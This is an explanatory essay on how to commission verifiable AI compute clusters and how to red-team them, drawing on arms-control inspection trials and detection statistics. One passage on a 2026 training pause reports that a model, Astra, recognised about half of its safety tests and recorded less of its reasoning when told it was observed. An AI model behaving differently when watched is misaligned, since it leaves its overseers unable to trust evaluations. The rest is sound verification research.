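During commissioning, the two sides find out how often honest work fails the cluster's checks and how often a hidden job passes them. The prover can also keep secret models and code out of the building until the protections have passed some tests.

There seems to be no published procedure for commissioning a verifiable cluster. Researchers have designed or tested many of the parts, and the sequence below suggests one order for them. It has five gates. Both sides set the pass marks for each gate before measuring starts, and work stops there until named people have signed a record of the agreed measurements.

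| Gate | What the parties measure | Who signs | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and sealing | Chips, cables and power feeds against the declared list; traffic and power while the machines are idle | The operator and the verifier's chief inspector | Counts and cameras from Scher and Thiergart, seals from MIRI; the idle test is a suggestion |
| Calibration on known workloads | How often honest work fails each check | Technical leads of both sides; their governments for the pass mark | Thresholds set on honest runs, from Karvonen and colleagues; their use as a gate is a suggestion |
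| Planted violations | Share of hidden jobs found, and how quickly | An independent test director, then both sides | Existing practice in testbeds; the pass mark is a suggestion |
| First real workload | Chip-hours explained, errors in the records, information disclosed | Both sides and the body that approved the research | Suggestion |
| Growth in size | The same error rates at each larger size | Both sides, again at each size | Gradual monitoring of internal links from Cankaya; the rest is a suggestion |

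### Inventory and calibration

Inspectors first compare the building's contents with the operator's declaration. They count the chips, read the serial numbers, trace the cables and seal the servers. In a small pilot, they can also take servers apart without damaging any that the researchers need. If the pilot requires four servers, the operator can buy six and let the verifier choose two at random to open. If the operator had altered one of the six, the verifier would have a one-in-three chance of opening it. With three altered servers, the chance of opening at least one would be 80 per cent. The prover can examine the verifier's taps in the same way, by opening spares that it picks itself.

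The parties then leave the cluster switched on but idle for perhaps a week. Even idle servers exchange small messages, such as clock signals and fault reports. Engineers should trace all of these to their sources now, because an unexplained message will be much harder to find among the traffic of a hundred experiments. They can also record the cluster's idle power use as a baseline for the power meters. Inspectors can use the week to try to send data out faster than the egress limit allows.

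The operator signs to confirm that the declaration is complete, so if an undeclared cable turns up later, the operator has made a false statement. The chief inspector signs for the count and the seals. If a repair breaks a seal, that server must pass the gate again.

Calibration has a precedent in nuclear testing. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* cites the Joint Verification Experiment as an inspiration for the field. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site, which let their governments compare methods of estimating the size of a blast. A 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests entered into force in 1990 with new verification rules.

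For a cluster, the known events would be jobs using published code and open-weight models, which both sides can run themselves. Engineers would record how often an honest rerun fails, how much power each type of job draws and how many entries are missing from the log. They should also cause faults deliberately, for example by unplugging a cable or restarting a server in the middle of a job. If the prover later blames a mismatch on a fault, inspectors can compare the mismatch with these examples.

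Rare errors take a long time to measure. The parties would need about 3,000 runs without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent, by the same arithmetic as for sampling. A pilot that ran 100 short jobs a day could complete these runs in a month, but one that ran 20 a day would take five months.

A prover planning to cheat would benefit from erratic results during calibration, because the parties would then have to accept larger differences as normal. The verifier should run the same jobs on identical machines of its own. If the main cluster is much less consistent, the operator should find the cause before anyone signs.

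*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests some strict thresholds for a ban on training, any of which could serve as a pass mark. Checks could account for more than 95 per cent of computation, operators could wipe the machines' memory every few minutes so that no newly trained model survived long enough for anyone to use it, or recomputation could reduce the capacity for hidden messages in the output to below 0.01 per cent. The post estimates that such measures could probably delay progress by at least a year if governments introduced them early enough. Its author knew of no prototype that reached the level needed to slow training substantially, so the post leaves open whether such checks are feasible at short notice.

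These thresholds are too strict for present equipment and too lenient for research. Amodo estimates that wiping one server's working memory takes 43 minutes, so it can't be done every few minutes. But a 32-chip pilot would pass a 95 per cent test with 3 per cent of its chip-hours unexplained, and that is enough time to develop some of the algorithms used in large models. Such a gap is tolerable under a ban on large training runs, but not under rules about what researchers may investigate.

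### Planted violations and the first real workload

At the third gate, a test team runs undeclared jobs that the operator knows about but the inspectors don't. The team varies the jobs' size, length and type, and records how many the inspectors find, how long they take to find them and how often they wrongly flag a legitimate one. If the inspectors find all of 30 planted jobs, the parties can be 95 per cent confident that they would find at least 90 per cent of similar ones. Showing a detection rate of at least 99 per cent with the same confidence would require them to find all of about 300. The result applies only to the kinds of violation the team tried.

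The inspectors should not know when the tests will happen or how many there will be, since people search harder when they expect to find something. But if the tests are secret, an operator caught running a real forbidden job could claim that it was a planted one. To prevent this, the test director should list the planted jobs beforehand and give both sides a hash of the list. Nobody could then add a job later without changing the hash.

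The test director needs to be independent of the engineers who built the equipment. At Lucid Computing's testbed, for example, a government-funded red team controls the test plan.

The first real workload, such as a safety test of an open-weight model, should be useful but contain nothing secret. Researchers cause problems that engineers' test jobs don't, because they cancel jobs, change their code halfway through and forget to record settings. The parties measure how many log entries are correct the first time, what share of chip-hours the log accounts for and how long each alarm takes to resolve. They should also ask the researchers how much time they lost to the procedure, because people who find it unbearable will look for ways around it.

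At this gate, the prover also checks what the verifier has learned. An article on AI verification in the national-security magazine War on the Rocks proposes a requirement called "filterability". The equipment should separate the answer to the agreed question from everything else an inspector might learn, and the inspected side should be able to confirm what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. According to the article, whether anyone can achieve this against a state remains conjecture. A first workload with no secrets is a low-risk way to look for failures. The prover can compare every file and message that reached the verifier with the list the two sides agreed on, and refuse to sign if it finds anything extra.

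The verifier signs for the records, and the body that approved the experiment confirms that researchers ran it as approved. Secret work can begin only after both steps, and it should start with a secret whose leak would do the prover little harm.

### The Amodo pilot

Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A prover who served a different model would have to falsify the traffic record or explain why the tokens do not match.

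After the July letter from AI company employees, Amodo described the system as work in progress. It published no results, completion date or source of funding with the description. The firm has separate projects on packet hashing, power analysis, tap design and memory wipes. The published wipe tests came from one of these projects, so they are evidence about a component, not the complete rack.

The pilot can help establish whether a declared model answered the prompts, and its builders will learn how often honest traffic and honest reruns fail to match on real equipment. They will learn much less about training or about whether an experiment had a permitted purpose. Even after a very successful pilot, a research cluster would still need most of its calibration.

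Amodo asks companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some tools can test several kinds of claim and others only one. This choice has to come before commissioning. Proving "only inference ran" requires a test that separates inference from training, while proving "this approved model answered" requires one that distinguishes similar models. Two racks with identical taps could therefore need different test jobs, planted violations and pass marks. Amodo would also like many more teams to build complete designs around specific claims, so that governments have other options if one design fails.

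### From one rack to tens of thousands of chips

In a one-rack pilot, inspectors can watch every machine and rerun every job. The figures below show how quickly this becomes impractical as the cluster grows. They assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip and an average of one failure per chip every five years.

| | 32 chips | 32,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chip failures | One every eight weeks | About 18 a day |
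| Total power | 45 kilowatts | 45 megawatts |
| Share of the cluster used by an eight-chip experiment | 25 per cent | 0.025 per cent |
| Similar chips needed to rerun all work once at the same speed | 32 | 32,000 |
| Units of 256 chips whose links need monitoring | Part of one | 125 |

In the pilot, an inspector can attend each repair and replace the seal. With 18 failures a day, technicians would be opening servers constantly, and a dishonest operator could use any of those repairs to alter a machine. The parties could instead keep a stock of servers that both had already examined and sealed. Technicians would replace the whole server and take the broken one to a workshop with cameras, so nobody would open a machine in the main hall.

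A larger cluster also has fast links between its racks, and Cankaya expects monitoring of these links to start gradually. This gives the parties a reason to expand the cluster in steps, perhaps eightfold each time, from 32 chips to 256, then to about 2,000 and 16,000. At each step, they would repeat a shorter version of the first three gates on the new equipment.

The parties should keep the planted violations the same size as the cluster grows. An eight-chip experiment that inspectors always found in the pilot would occupy only 0.4 per cent of a 2,000-chip cluster. If the test director scaled up the planted violations with the cluster, the detection rate might stay constant even though inspectors could no longer find the small experiments that originally worried them. When detection drops, the parties can divide the cluster into separate blocks, each with its own gateway and log, and connect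 blocks only for experiments that need them.

The failures of a single rack reveal little about a country, but a cluster's records become more revealing as it grows. War on the Rocks warns that a series of narrow reports can show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that outages can show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images and data on hiring and supply chains, these records might indicate how quickly a state could mobilise its chips in a crisis. At every stage of growth, the parties therefore need to review what they report, and could replace daily totals with monthly ones where the rules allow it.

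### Ten false alarms a day

Suppose a large cluster runs 10,000 workloads a day and an automated screen checks them all. If the screen wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of honest workloads, inspectors will receive about ten false alarms a day. If the prover also runs one forbidden job a month and the screen always flags it, only about one alarm in 300 will be real.

Each alarm might take two people a day to investigate, which would require 20 inspectors on duty every day. After several hundred innocent explanations, the inspectors would probably start accepting them too easily. A prover could encourage this by running many harmless jobs that look suspicious.

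On a pilot with 20 workloads a day, the same screen would produce one false alarm every 50 days. The operators might run it for a month, see no false alarms and conclude that it was ready for a large cluster. Calibration has to measure the error rate precisely enough for the number of jobs the cluster will eventually run, which takes many more trials than the pilot itself needs.

A second test can reduce false alarms to one every ten days if it clears 99 per cent of the honest jobs that the first test flagged. But if it also clears a tenth of the forbidden jobs, the parties will lose a tenth of their real detections. This calculation assumes that the tests fail independently, which they may not. A defective chip could affect both a job's output and its running time, so separate tests of output and running time would both flag an honest job.

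The parties could also raise the threshold of the first test, which would reduce false alarms but miss more violations. Engineers can measure how many more violations they would miss for each false alarm avoided, but they cannot determine which trade-off is acceptable, because that depends on how much damage one missed experiment could do and how much suspicion the agreement could survive.

### Three inspections or seven

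The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar disagreement in early 1963, while negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. War on the Rocks points out that both figures came from political judgement rather than from technical experts. Each government had to decide how much uncertainty to accept, because more visits gave more assurance but also more opportunities for espionage.

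Suppose there were 100 unidentified tremors a year and ten were secret tests. Inspectors who picked sites at random would have a 53 per cent chance of visiting at least one test site in seven inspections, but only 27 per cent in three. If there were only one secret test, the chances would be 7 and 3 per cent. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but no quota of this size could have guaranteed that they would find a test. A government that wanted certainty would have had to refuse the treaty or demand access the other side was unlikely to grant.

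The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, and the negotiations failed to produce a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive inspection.

The equivalent of the quota for an AI cluster is the number of alarms that entitles the verifier to look more closely. Technical staff can sign the measured error rates at the calibration gate, but their governments should sign the pass mark. *War on the Rocks* describes a possible agreement in which a jointly run technical secretariat compares records of chip use with inventories and requests access when something looks wrong. The two countries would decide in advance what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one. Otherwise, every alarm could become a diplomatic dispute, and domestic opponents of the agreement could use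 the remaining uncertainty to demand more inspections than the other side would accept.

Better technology will not settle the question permanently. The article mainly argues that a tool that detects more violations can also infer more secrets from the same data, including data the verifier stored years earlier. A government that agreed to a certain level of access might want to withdraw it once analysis improved. MIRI's design reduces this risk by leaving the original data with the prover, but does not remove it, because the reports that leave the verification cluster also accumulate.

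The article acknowledges another weakness in the comparison with nuclear weapons. Some arms-control agreements depended on both sides accepting that they were vulnerable and roughly equal. If a short lead in AI could give one country lasting dominance, the leader would have little reason to accept even a very accurate verification system.

### Plan A and the restart of training

*AI 2040: Plan A* applies a staged restart to the whole industry. The AI Futures Project says that in this scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Second-hand accounts describe an agreement, then a pause on new models while existing ones remain available to users, then a return to training at sites that can prove what they are running. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, those sites would enter basic facts, such as the size of their training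 runs, in a public database, and it would have to be possible to prove that they ran the code they claimed to run.

The middle stage is the hardest to begin quickly. If inference continues during the pause, inspectors must be able to confirm from the first day that nobody is training on the same chips. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, thinks the tools are not ready, and that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification would then allow the data centres to reopen. He describes himself as a non-expert, but IFP reached a similar conclusion in August.

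In that case, the gates would determine the order in which sites reopened. Inference on approved models could return first, because recomputation can already check it fairly well. Training on a single server would come later, and training across many servers last. Each month of delay would be expensive, so governments would come under pressure to approve sites before the inspectors had finished. Work on calibration before any agreement would lower the cost of signing the treaty by shortening the closure.

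Tom Davidson objects that if the agreement later collapses, the race that follows might be faster and more dangerous than the one it stopped. Plan A allows the world's stock of chips to grow while restricting their use for research that would make AI more capable. Davidson calls these chips "dry tinder" because their owners could quickly redirect them to that research once the rules no longer applied.

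The plan accepts that the extra chips would be dangerous if the international slowdown broke down. It still favours building them, arguing that governments can guard chips more easily than algorithms, which would leak to secret projects, and that more computing would let developers choose safer but less efficient methods. To limit the danger, it would place each country's new data centres within its rival's reach. This precaution could well be needed, since one of the plan's authors puts the chance that such a slowdown would break down or seriously degrade in its first ten years at about 50 per cent.

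Critics have also suggested slowing AI development mainly by limiting chips, while letting algorithms improve. In the discussion of the scenario's release, a contributor from Lightcone, an organisation whose staff worked on the scenario, thought that heavy restrictions on chip supply might by themselves gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. A reply on the AI Futures Project's announcement listed this among about five plans competitive with the published one. Limiting chips would leave less hardware to redirect, but a secret project would need fewer chips as algorithms improved.

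A single research cluster has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the operator installs 10,000 chips when the inspectors have approved only 32, the other 9,968 are available to anyone willing to break the agreement. The operator should have chips delivered in batches, each arriving only after the previous stage has passed inspection. This costs more than one large order, and a delay in approving a stage also delays the factory, but the parties would never have many more chips on site than they could monitor.

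### A restart without outside signatures

OpenAI, for example, decided for itself when to resume its largest training run in 2026. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), the company paused the run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests, and restarted the run on 28 August.

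Stopping was expensive, and a company that does so voluntarily deserves some credit. But the tests had serious limits. Astra identified about half of them as tests, and it recorded much less of its reasoning when testers told it someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. OpenAI's safety rules, revised in 2025, allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

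80,000 Hours sees competition as the main reason companies won't slow down on their own, because every week of delay gives rivals a chance to take customers, investors and researchers. A verifiable cluster's operator would face the same pressure at each gate, so the people who sign off on each stage should not depend on the operator for their jobs, and an inconclusive test should count as a failure. The cluster would then stay at its current size, running the work it had already passed tests for, until the testers could reach a conclusion.

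## How red teams test the verification mechanisms

A red team that tests a cluster's verification plays a dishonest operator. It already controls the building, the servers and the administrators' passwords, and it tries to get a false claim past the verifier. In an intrusion test, the team starts outside and tries to get in. Guards and firewalls do not stop an operator from falsifying its own job log, so a cluster could pass the intrusion test and fail the verification test. The reverse could also happen, because a thief can copy the weights even when the log is accurate.

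Suppose the claim is "only inference ran this month". The evidence might include the job log, hashes of the network traffic, power readings and a sample of recomputed answers. The red team would succeed if it finished a useful training job during the month and the verifier still accepted the claim. If it falsified the power readings but recomputation exposed the job, it would have found a weakness in one mechanism but failed to get the false claim accepted. The weakness would still be worth recording, because another cluster might rely more heavily on power readings.

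Much of the early work took place on paper. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) described ten methods, gave an example of how a cheater might evade each, and left the red-teaming of complete verification regimes to future work. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* calls for critics to attack its proposed design on paper before anyone attacks it in a laboratory. MIRI released its system overview as a draft full of firm assertions, hoping that experts would point out the mistakes. Such criticism requires few resources and can eliminate a bad design early, but it cannot reveal a badly installed cable or a driver that behaves differently from its manual.

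Some laboratory trials have included simulated cheating. Karvonen and colleagues tested DiFR on a secretly compressed model, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried their traffic limit on a training method that needs little communication. In both cases, the check's developers also chose the cheats. They had no reason to hide anything, but they were unlikely to think of an attack they had overlooked when designing the check.

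### Lucid Computing's testbed

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project that gives these two jobs to different organisations. The testbed is inside a government-funded research institute that runs computing clusters for users in its own country. Lucid does not name the institute or say who is paying for the project or how much it costs.

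The first version covers three claims and adds verification equipment to two servers, each with eight H100 chips, while the cluster continues its ordinary work.

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Where the chips are | An identity built into the server's hardware, which inspectors tie to a physical location |
| How the chips are being used | A signed list of jobs, compared with measurements of power and network traffic |
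| Which model is loaded | Attestation by the main processors and the AI chips |

In each server, a small separate processor starts before the main machine, checks the firmware and signs the power readings. Network equipment limits and measures the traffic without storing its contents. Another machine inside the cluster compares all these signals with the list of jobs and issues a signed receipt. Each receipt includes a fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can remove one from the series unnoticed. This first version does not depend on recomputation, but Lucid intends to build a recomputation prototype that red teams can attack in its partners' research clusters.

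Lucid builds and repairs the system. The host institute has technical authority over the attacks and writes the test plan, which Lucid does not see in advance. Lucid therefore cannot prepare for particular attacks or exclude those that might embarrass it. The red team may try to substitute firmware, forge signed statements, falsify power readings, hide network traffic, exploit stray signals and physically tamper with the equipment.

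The institute hosts the cluster, so it is less independent of the cluster than of Lucid. This suits the test, because the suspect in a real agreement would be the operator, and the institute's staff know their machines as well as a dishonest operator would. But an institute might hesitate to publish a weakness that also affected its other users. The two organisations have therefore agreed to settle a publication protocol before testing begins, under which they will publish the results whether the system passes or fails.

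A publication rule of this kind prevents a developer from testing ten times and announcing the one success. The parties could follow it and still withhold instructions for an attack. They could announce at once that a claim had failed, how serious the failure was and how much effort the attack took, then publish the technical details after engineers had repaired the fault. They would need to agree in advance on a deadline for publishing those details, because otherwise the details could stay secret for as long as the fault went unrepaired.

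Lucid has also set acceptance targets. Its estimate of computation from power readings should be within 10 per cent of benchmarks for the H100. The system should detect an unauthorised change in the chips' location and any network traffic above the approved limits. Lucid should have fixed every flaw found during the test cycle that is rated "high" or "critical" on the standard scale for software vulnerabilities.

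The power target would leave enough room to hide a small experiment. Sixteen chips supply 11,520 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the estimate were 10 per cent too low throughout, it would miss about 1,150 chip-hours, and an experiment of 10<sup>21</sup> operations needs only about 700. The system would have to detect such an experiment from the job list and the other measurements. The two detection targets do not specify how often or how quickly the system has to succeed, and the target for repairs covers only the flaws that the red team finds.

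The project is meant to last 18 months. Amodo describes the testbed as already operating, while Lucid describes the project as just starting, and neither reports any results. Lucid hopes to show that a competent team has been paid to try to break a complete system installed in a working data centre. It cites an assessment by Amodo that found good progress on the algorithms for recomputation. According to the assessment, the security of recomputation servers, the installation of network taps and physical audits were behind schedule, and red-teaming of recomputation had not started.

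Lucid says the result will not be good enough for a treaty. It does not know how to scale the system from two servers to 100,000 chips, and the hardest part would be installing and inspecting so many devices. The testbed also cannot detect chips outside the retrofitted servers.

Lucid Computing offers researchers a second site, at a production data centre in Sunnyvale, California. Its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* says qualified researchers can install monitoring equipment there free of charge if they commit to publishing the results. The site had one cabinet, and AI chips were not guaranteed, so it suits trials of power, network and physical checks better than attempts to disguise a workload. Small teams could use it to test whether a device survives ordinary maintenance before a red team spends time on it.

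### Forty real weapons and 32 fakes

Arms-control researchers have already run a large trial with deliberate cheating. The Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP* explains that the US Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency set up a joint project in 1963 to find out whether possible disarmament measures were technically feasible. The project culminated in 1967 in Field Test 34 (FT-34), which examined whether inspectors could tell that a country was really destroying nuclear weapons. The United States had offered to dismantle weapons and transfer 60,000 kilograms of their weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union did the same with 40,000.

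The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), the final report on FT-34, describes four months of trials at four working weapons plants. The organisers mixed 32 fakes with 40 real weapons due for retirement. The 26 inspectors, all but one of them serving officers, had experience of nuclear weapons or chemistry and received ten days of training. They worked in teams of two or four with different levels of access, and each team had to judge whether each weapon was real or fake. Specialists from the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, followed the inspectors and noted every secret the procedure exposed.

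| What inspectors could examine | Fakes identified | Real weapons called fake | Classified items exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outside of the weapon | 3% | 15% | 34 |
| Also the view through open access doors, and Geiger counter readings | 40% | 10% | 41 |
| Also photographs and instruments that identify radioactive materials | 53% | 8% | 60 |
| Also X-ray images | 62% | 5% | 112 |

With the least access, the inspectors were right 48 per cent of the time. Calling every weapon real would have been right 56 per cent of the time, because 40 of the 72 were real. The inspectors were told to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason for doubting it, but the report found signs that some had guessed. The amount of access affected accuracy much more than the size of the team, which made little difference.

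The detection rates also depended on the fakes, of which the organisers made four types. Three were meant to become recognisable one after another as inspectors got more access, and the fourth, a modified training warhead from an anti-aircraft missile, was meant to pass at every level of access. The organisers therefore expected inspectors to catch none of the fakes at the lowest level and 75 per cent at the highest. A government trying to cheat would have used only the fourth type, so the 62 per cent in the table is a poor guide to how many of its fakes the inspectors would have caught.

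In a later paper exercise, weapons-laboratory staff judged the same weapons as if they had watched the whole dismantling. All their answers were correct, though some staff were still only 99 per cent sure that the weapons would have worked. But this access would have revealed the complete designs. Experts scored the secrets by their value to a foreign country. On average, they gave 445 points to the information added by full access, 97 to what the X-ray images added and 9 to what the outside of the weapon revealed.

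The inspectors did far worse in the laboratories, where they had to confirm the quality of the recovered uranium and plutonium using equipment the host controlled. The host manipulated 187 of the 504 operations, and the inspectors detected seven of these manipulations, or about 4 per cent. Most of these detections resulted from equipment faults or mistakes by laboratory staff. The report concluded that inspectors should analyse such samples only in a laboratory under their complete control.

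The manipulation made samples appear to contain about 2 per cent more of the valuable uranium isotope than they did. Specialists thought that a host could raise this to about 5 per cent before skilled inspectors would probably notice. On a transfer of 60,000 kilograms, even 5 per cent would have let the host keep almost 3,000 kilograms.

The inspectors also tried to reconcile the weight of the weapons going in with that of the material coming out. Unreliable scales and copying errors left as much as 800 pounds unexplained in one batch. This was about 3 per cent of the batch's weight, but it equalled about 93 per cent of the weight of the nuclear material recovered from a batch. Compute accounting has the same problem, because 3 per cent of a month's chip-hours on a 10,000-chip cluster would be enough for about 300 experiments of 10<sup>21</sup> operations each.

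FT-34 took about 43 person-years. The US Atomic Energy Commission's *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), an internal memorandum, records that its staff had expected such a test to be of doubtful value. But the trial found leaks that a paper exercise would probably have missed. Inspectors worked out the dimensions of secret components from empty, unclassified containers, and one team collected a tiny sample of material from a work area that staff had cleaned.

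### The UK-Norway exercises

Four decades later, the United Kingdom and Norway tried out inspections at close to full scale, but the published accounts describe no deliberate cheating. *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (2010) reports on an exercise in Norway in June 2009. Norway played Torland, a fictional nuclear power that was dismantling a bomb, and British experts played inspectors from Luvania, a country without nuclear weapons. Swapping roles helped avoid spreading weapons knowledge and let each side see the problem from the other's position. A radioactive cobalt source took the place of plutonium.

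The two countries had jointly built an "information barrier", a radiation detector that showed a green light if the declared material was present and a red one if not, then deleted the measurements. The inspectors also used cameras, radiation sweeps and tamper-evident seals. They added glitter to each seal in a random pattern and photographed it so the host could not replace the seal with a copy.

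The detector gave the right answer all four times. Despite "obvious weaknesses" in the technology, the procedures and the host's security, the inspectors reported high confidence that the object they were following had gone through the declared process, and the host was equally confident that it had protected its secrets. Some seals peeled off painted walls, and at times there were so few escorts that inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised. The inspectors could not show that the object had started out as a bomb of the declared type, which specialists call the initialisation problem.

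For a second exercise, in December 2010, the planners made the host less cooperative. *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (UK-Norway Initiative, 2012) explains that Britain, now playing the host country Torland, was told to put security first, act as if it had little experience of inspections, and respond to requests without volunteering anything. The host refused to supply maps and insisted on providing and operating all the equipment. It let in four inspectors at a time for at most 75 minutes, much of which they spent changing into protective clothing.

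The inspectors, played by Norwegians, achieved their objectives but had little confidence in the results. They could not identify the routes by which the host might have diverted material. The two sides agreed on a way to check equipment supplied by the host. Inspectors chose two sets of seals at random, took one set away for destructive testing and had the host apply the other. But both sides lost sight of the second set before it was in place, so the inspectors could not rule out a substitution.

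The inspectors were confident in their findings when the host cooperated and much less so when it was obstructive. No cheating had been planted, so nobody could know whether either level of confidence was justified. A clever host that was cheating would presumably cooperate too. The UK-Norway Initiative noticed that relations became friendlier during the week in 2009 and warned that inspectors needed to keep their professional detachment. It also called for a way to measure confidence.

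Confidence can also collapse without good reason. In 2010 and 2011, the United States and Britain held a similar exercise, described in Hauck and Russell's *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (2016). Teams from two fictional nuclear powers negotiated the measuring equipment and the rules for using it, then carried out a monitoring visit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* concludes from the exercise that participants' shared confidence in the process could be easily disrupted. Asking inspectors how confident they feel is therefore a poor substitute for counting what they catch.

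### What carries over to computing

The most directly applicable result is from the FT-34 laboratories, where inspectors who used the host's spectrometers learned what the host wanted them to learn. The same is true of power meters and monitoring software. This result supports MIRI's plan to have each side supply some of the machines that rerun the work. Those machines would still be in the prover's building, so a red team should attack them too.

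FT-34 also found that more access exposed both more cheating and more secrets. Computing may partly avoid this trade-off, because a machine in the verification cluster can examine a secret program in full and report only whether it passed. The information barrier worked the same way, although it could recognise only one kind of material. Software can check far more complicated rules, but it is much harder for both sides to inspect for hidden functions.

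The initialisation problem also arises for the claim about which model is loaded. A hash can show that two sets of weights are identical, but not that they belong to the developer's best model. The prover might register a weaker model and keep the better one elsewhere. Nobody could detonate the Odin bomb to check that it was real, but a verifier can at least run the declared model and compare its abilities with those of the developer's public products.

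Seals are less useful for data than for warheads because data can be copied. A warhead that inspectors have followed from room to room cannot also be somewhere else. Inspectors can use a continuous record of a sealed server to verify facts about the server and its later use, but not to rule out that the prover copied a model before the first seal went on.

Cheating also spreads more easily in a cluster. The organisers of FT-34 had to build every fake separately, and each one was a new risk for the cheater. In a cluster, a cheater may be able to exploit one software flaw on 10,000 servers at once. Software also makes tests easier to repeat. A team can run a disguised job a thousand times with small variations, while FT-34 had only 32 fakes. But results become out of date much faster, because a new driver or chip can remove an old weakness or introduce another.

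### What the red team should get

The red team needs at least as much access as a dishonest operator would have. It should be able to open servers, replace firmware, edit logs and read the full design of every check. It should not know which samples the verifier will draw, because a real prover would not know. If the red team fails when part of the system has been kept secret from it, the designers will not know whether the system is strong or the secrecy merely slowed the team down.

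Budgets are harder to make realistic, since no test can match what a state might spend over several years. The best the parties can do is state the budget in the result. "A team of six failed to defeat the claim in four months, with two spare servers to take apart" is more informative than "the system passed". They could also increase the budget in steps and record the amount at which the first attack succeeds, which would avoid paying a large team to spend a year attacking a check that one engineer can defeat in a week.

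The red team should have to conceal a job that would be worth hiding. The test director could set an agreed training task and require the team to produce a model that reaches a certain score. Otherwise, the team might claim success for hiding a job too short to learn anything from. If the claim being tested depends on keeping the result inside the building, the team should also have to get it out, though a researcher who can remember the result may not need a network connection.

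Red teams can test openly or in secret, depending on what the parties want to learn. In an open test, engineers on both sides know that an attack is in progress and can study each failure in detail. Secret tests, like the planted jobs at start-up, better indicate how inspectors perform day to day. A sensible order is to find the technical faults with open tests, then test the inspectors in secret.

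Unlike Lucid, a state gains by keeping quiet if its own experts discover a weakness in a mechanism that its rival relies on. Each side should therefore attack the equipment as both prover and verifier, much as Britain and Norway exchanged roles. Either side could still hide its best discovery, but the other would be more likely to have found it too. An outside team with a duty to report everything would be a further safeguard.

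### Scoring the result

A detection rate is the share of forbidden jobs that the inspectors find. It should always come with a description of the jobs, because a test director can raise the rate by planting ones that are easy to find. Separate rates for large and small jobs, and for simple and sophisticated disguises, are more useful than one average. FT-34's four types of fake show that an average can hide large differences.

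Time to detection matters because a late discovery may be worthless. If inspectors need three weeks to recognise an eight-chip experiment that takes four days, they can punish the prover but cannot stop it from learning the result. Three weeks would be quick for detecting a six-month training run. Red teams should measure from the start of the hidden job until the verifier has enough evidence to act, which may be some time after the first alarm.

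The parties should also measure the time and resources a cheater would need for evasion. Suppose the red team succeeds, but the disguise makes the job run at a fiftieth of its normal speed. The four-day experiment would then take more than six months, and a large training run would be impractical. Even though the red team evaded it, the mechanism would still prevent most of what it was meant to prevent. The parties should record the extra chips and specialist staff needed, and the number of people who would have to keep the secret, because each of them is a potential whistleblower.

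To measure false accusations, the test has to include honest jobs, preferably odd ones that crash or change halfway through. The proportion of honest jobs also affects how likely an accusation is to be correct. In FT-34, eight of every 18 weapons were fake. With X-ray images, inspectors found 62 per cent of the fakes and wrongly accused 5 per cent of the real weapons, so about nine out of ten accusations were correct. If only one weapon in 100 had been fake, the same error rates would have made about eight out of nine accusations wrong. A red-team test almost always has a much higher share of cheating than ordinary operation, so accusations will look more reliable in the test than they would be in service.

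Measuring leakage requires separate observers. The inspectors in FT-34 picked up only 56 per cent of the classified information that the specialists saw exposed, so asking inspectors what they learned would have missed nearly half of it. In a cluster, the prover should appoint a team to examine everything the verifier received and work out what a rival's analysts could infer from it, including by combining reports that look harmless on their own. The team should rate the value of each secret as well as count them, because a hundred job durations may matter less than one clue to a new training method.

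The test report should list these scores separately because improving one often worsens another, and a single total would hide that trade-off from the governments that have to accept it.

### What 30 failed attacks prove

Suppose a red team makes 30 attempts to get a false claim accepted and fails every time. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of 30 failures is

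(1 − *p*)<sup>30</sup>

If a red team's 30 independent attempts all fail, its true success rate *p* could still be as high as 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This limit is the value of *p* at which the chance of 30 failures falls to 5 per cent, or 1 − 0.05<sup>1/30</sup>. A single success would raise the limit to about 15 per cent.

Whether 10 per cent is acceptable depends on what happens when a cheater fails. If every failure sets off an alarm, a prover with a one-in-ten chance of success has a nine-in-ten chance of being caught, and few governments would take that risk. If failures go unnoticed, the prover can keep trying, and after ten independent attempts it would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. Test reports should therefore give separate counts for the attempts that the verifier noticed and those that failed unnoticed.

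Real attempts are not independent, however, because a red team usually tries several versions of a few ideas. If 30 attempts consist of six versions each of five ideas, and all the versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the test contains only five independent trials. The limit then rises from about 10 to 45 per cent.

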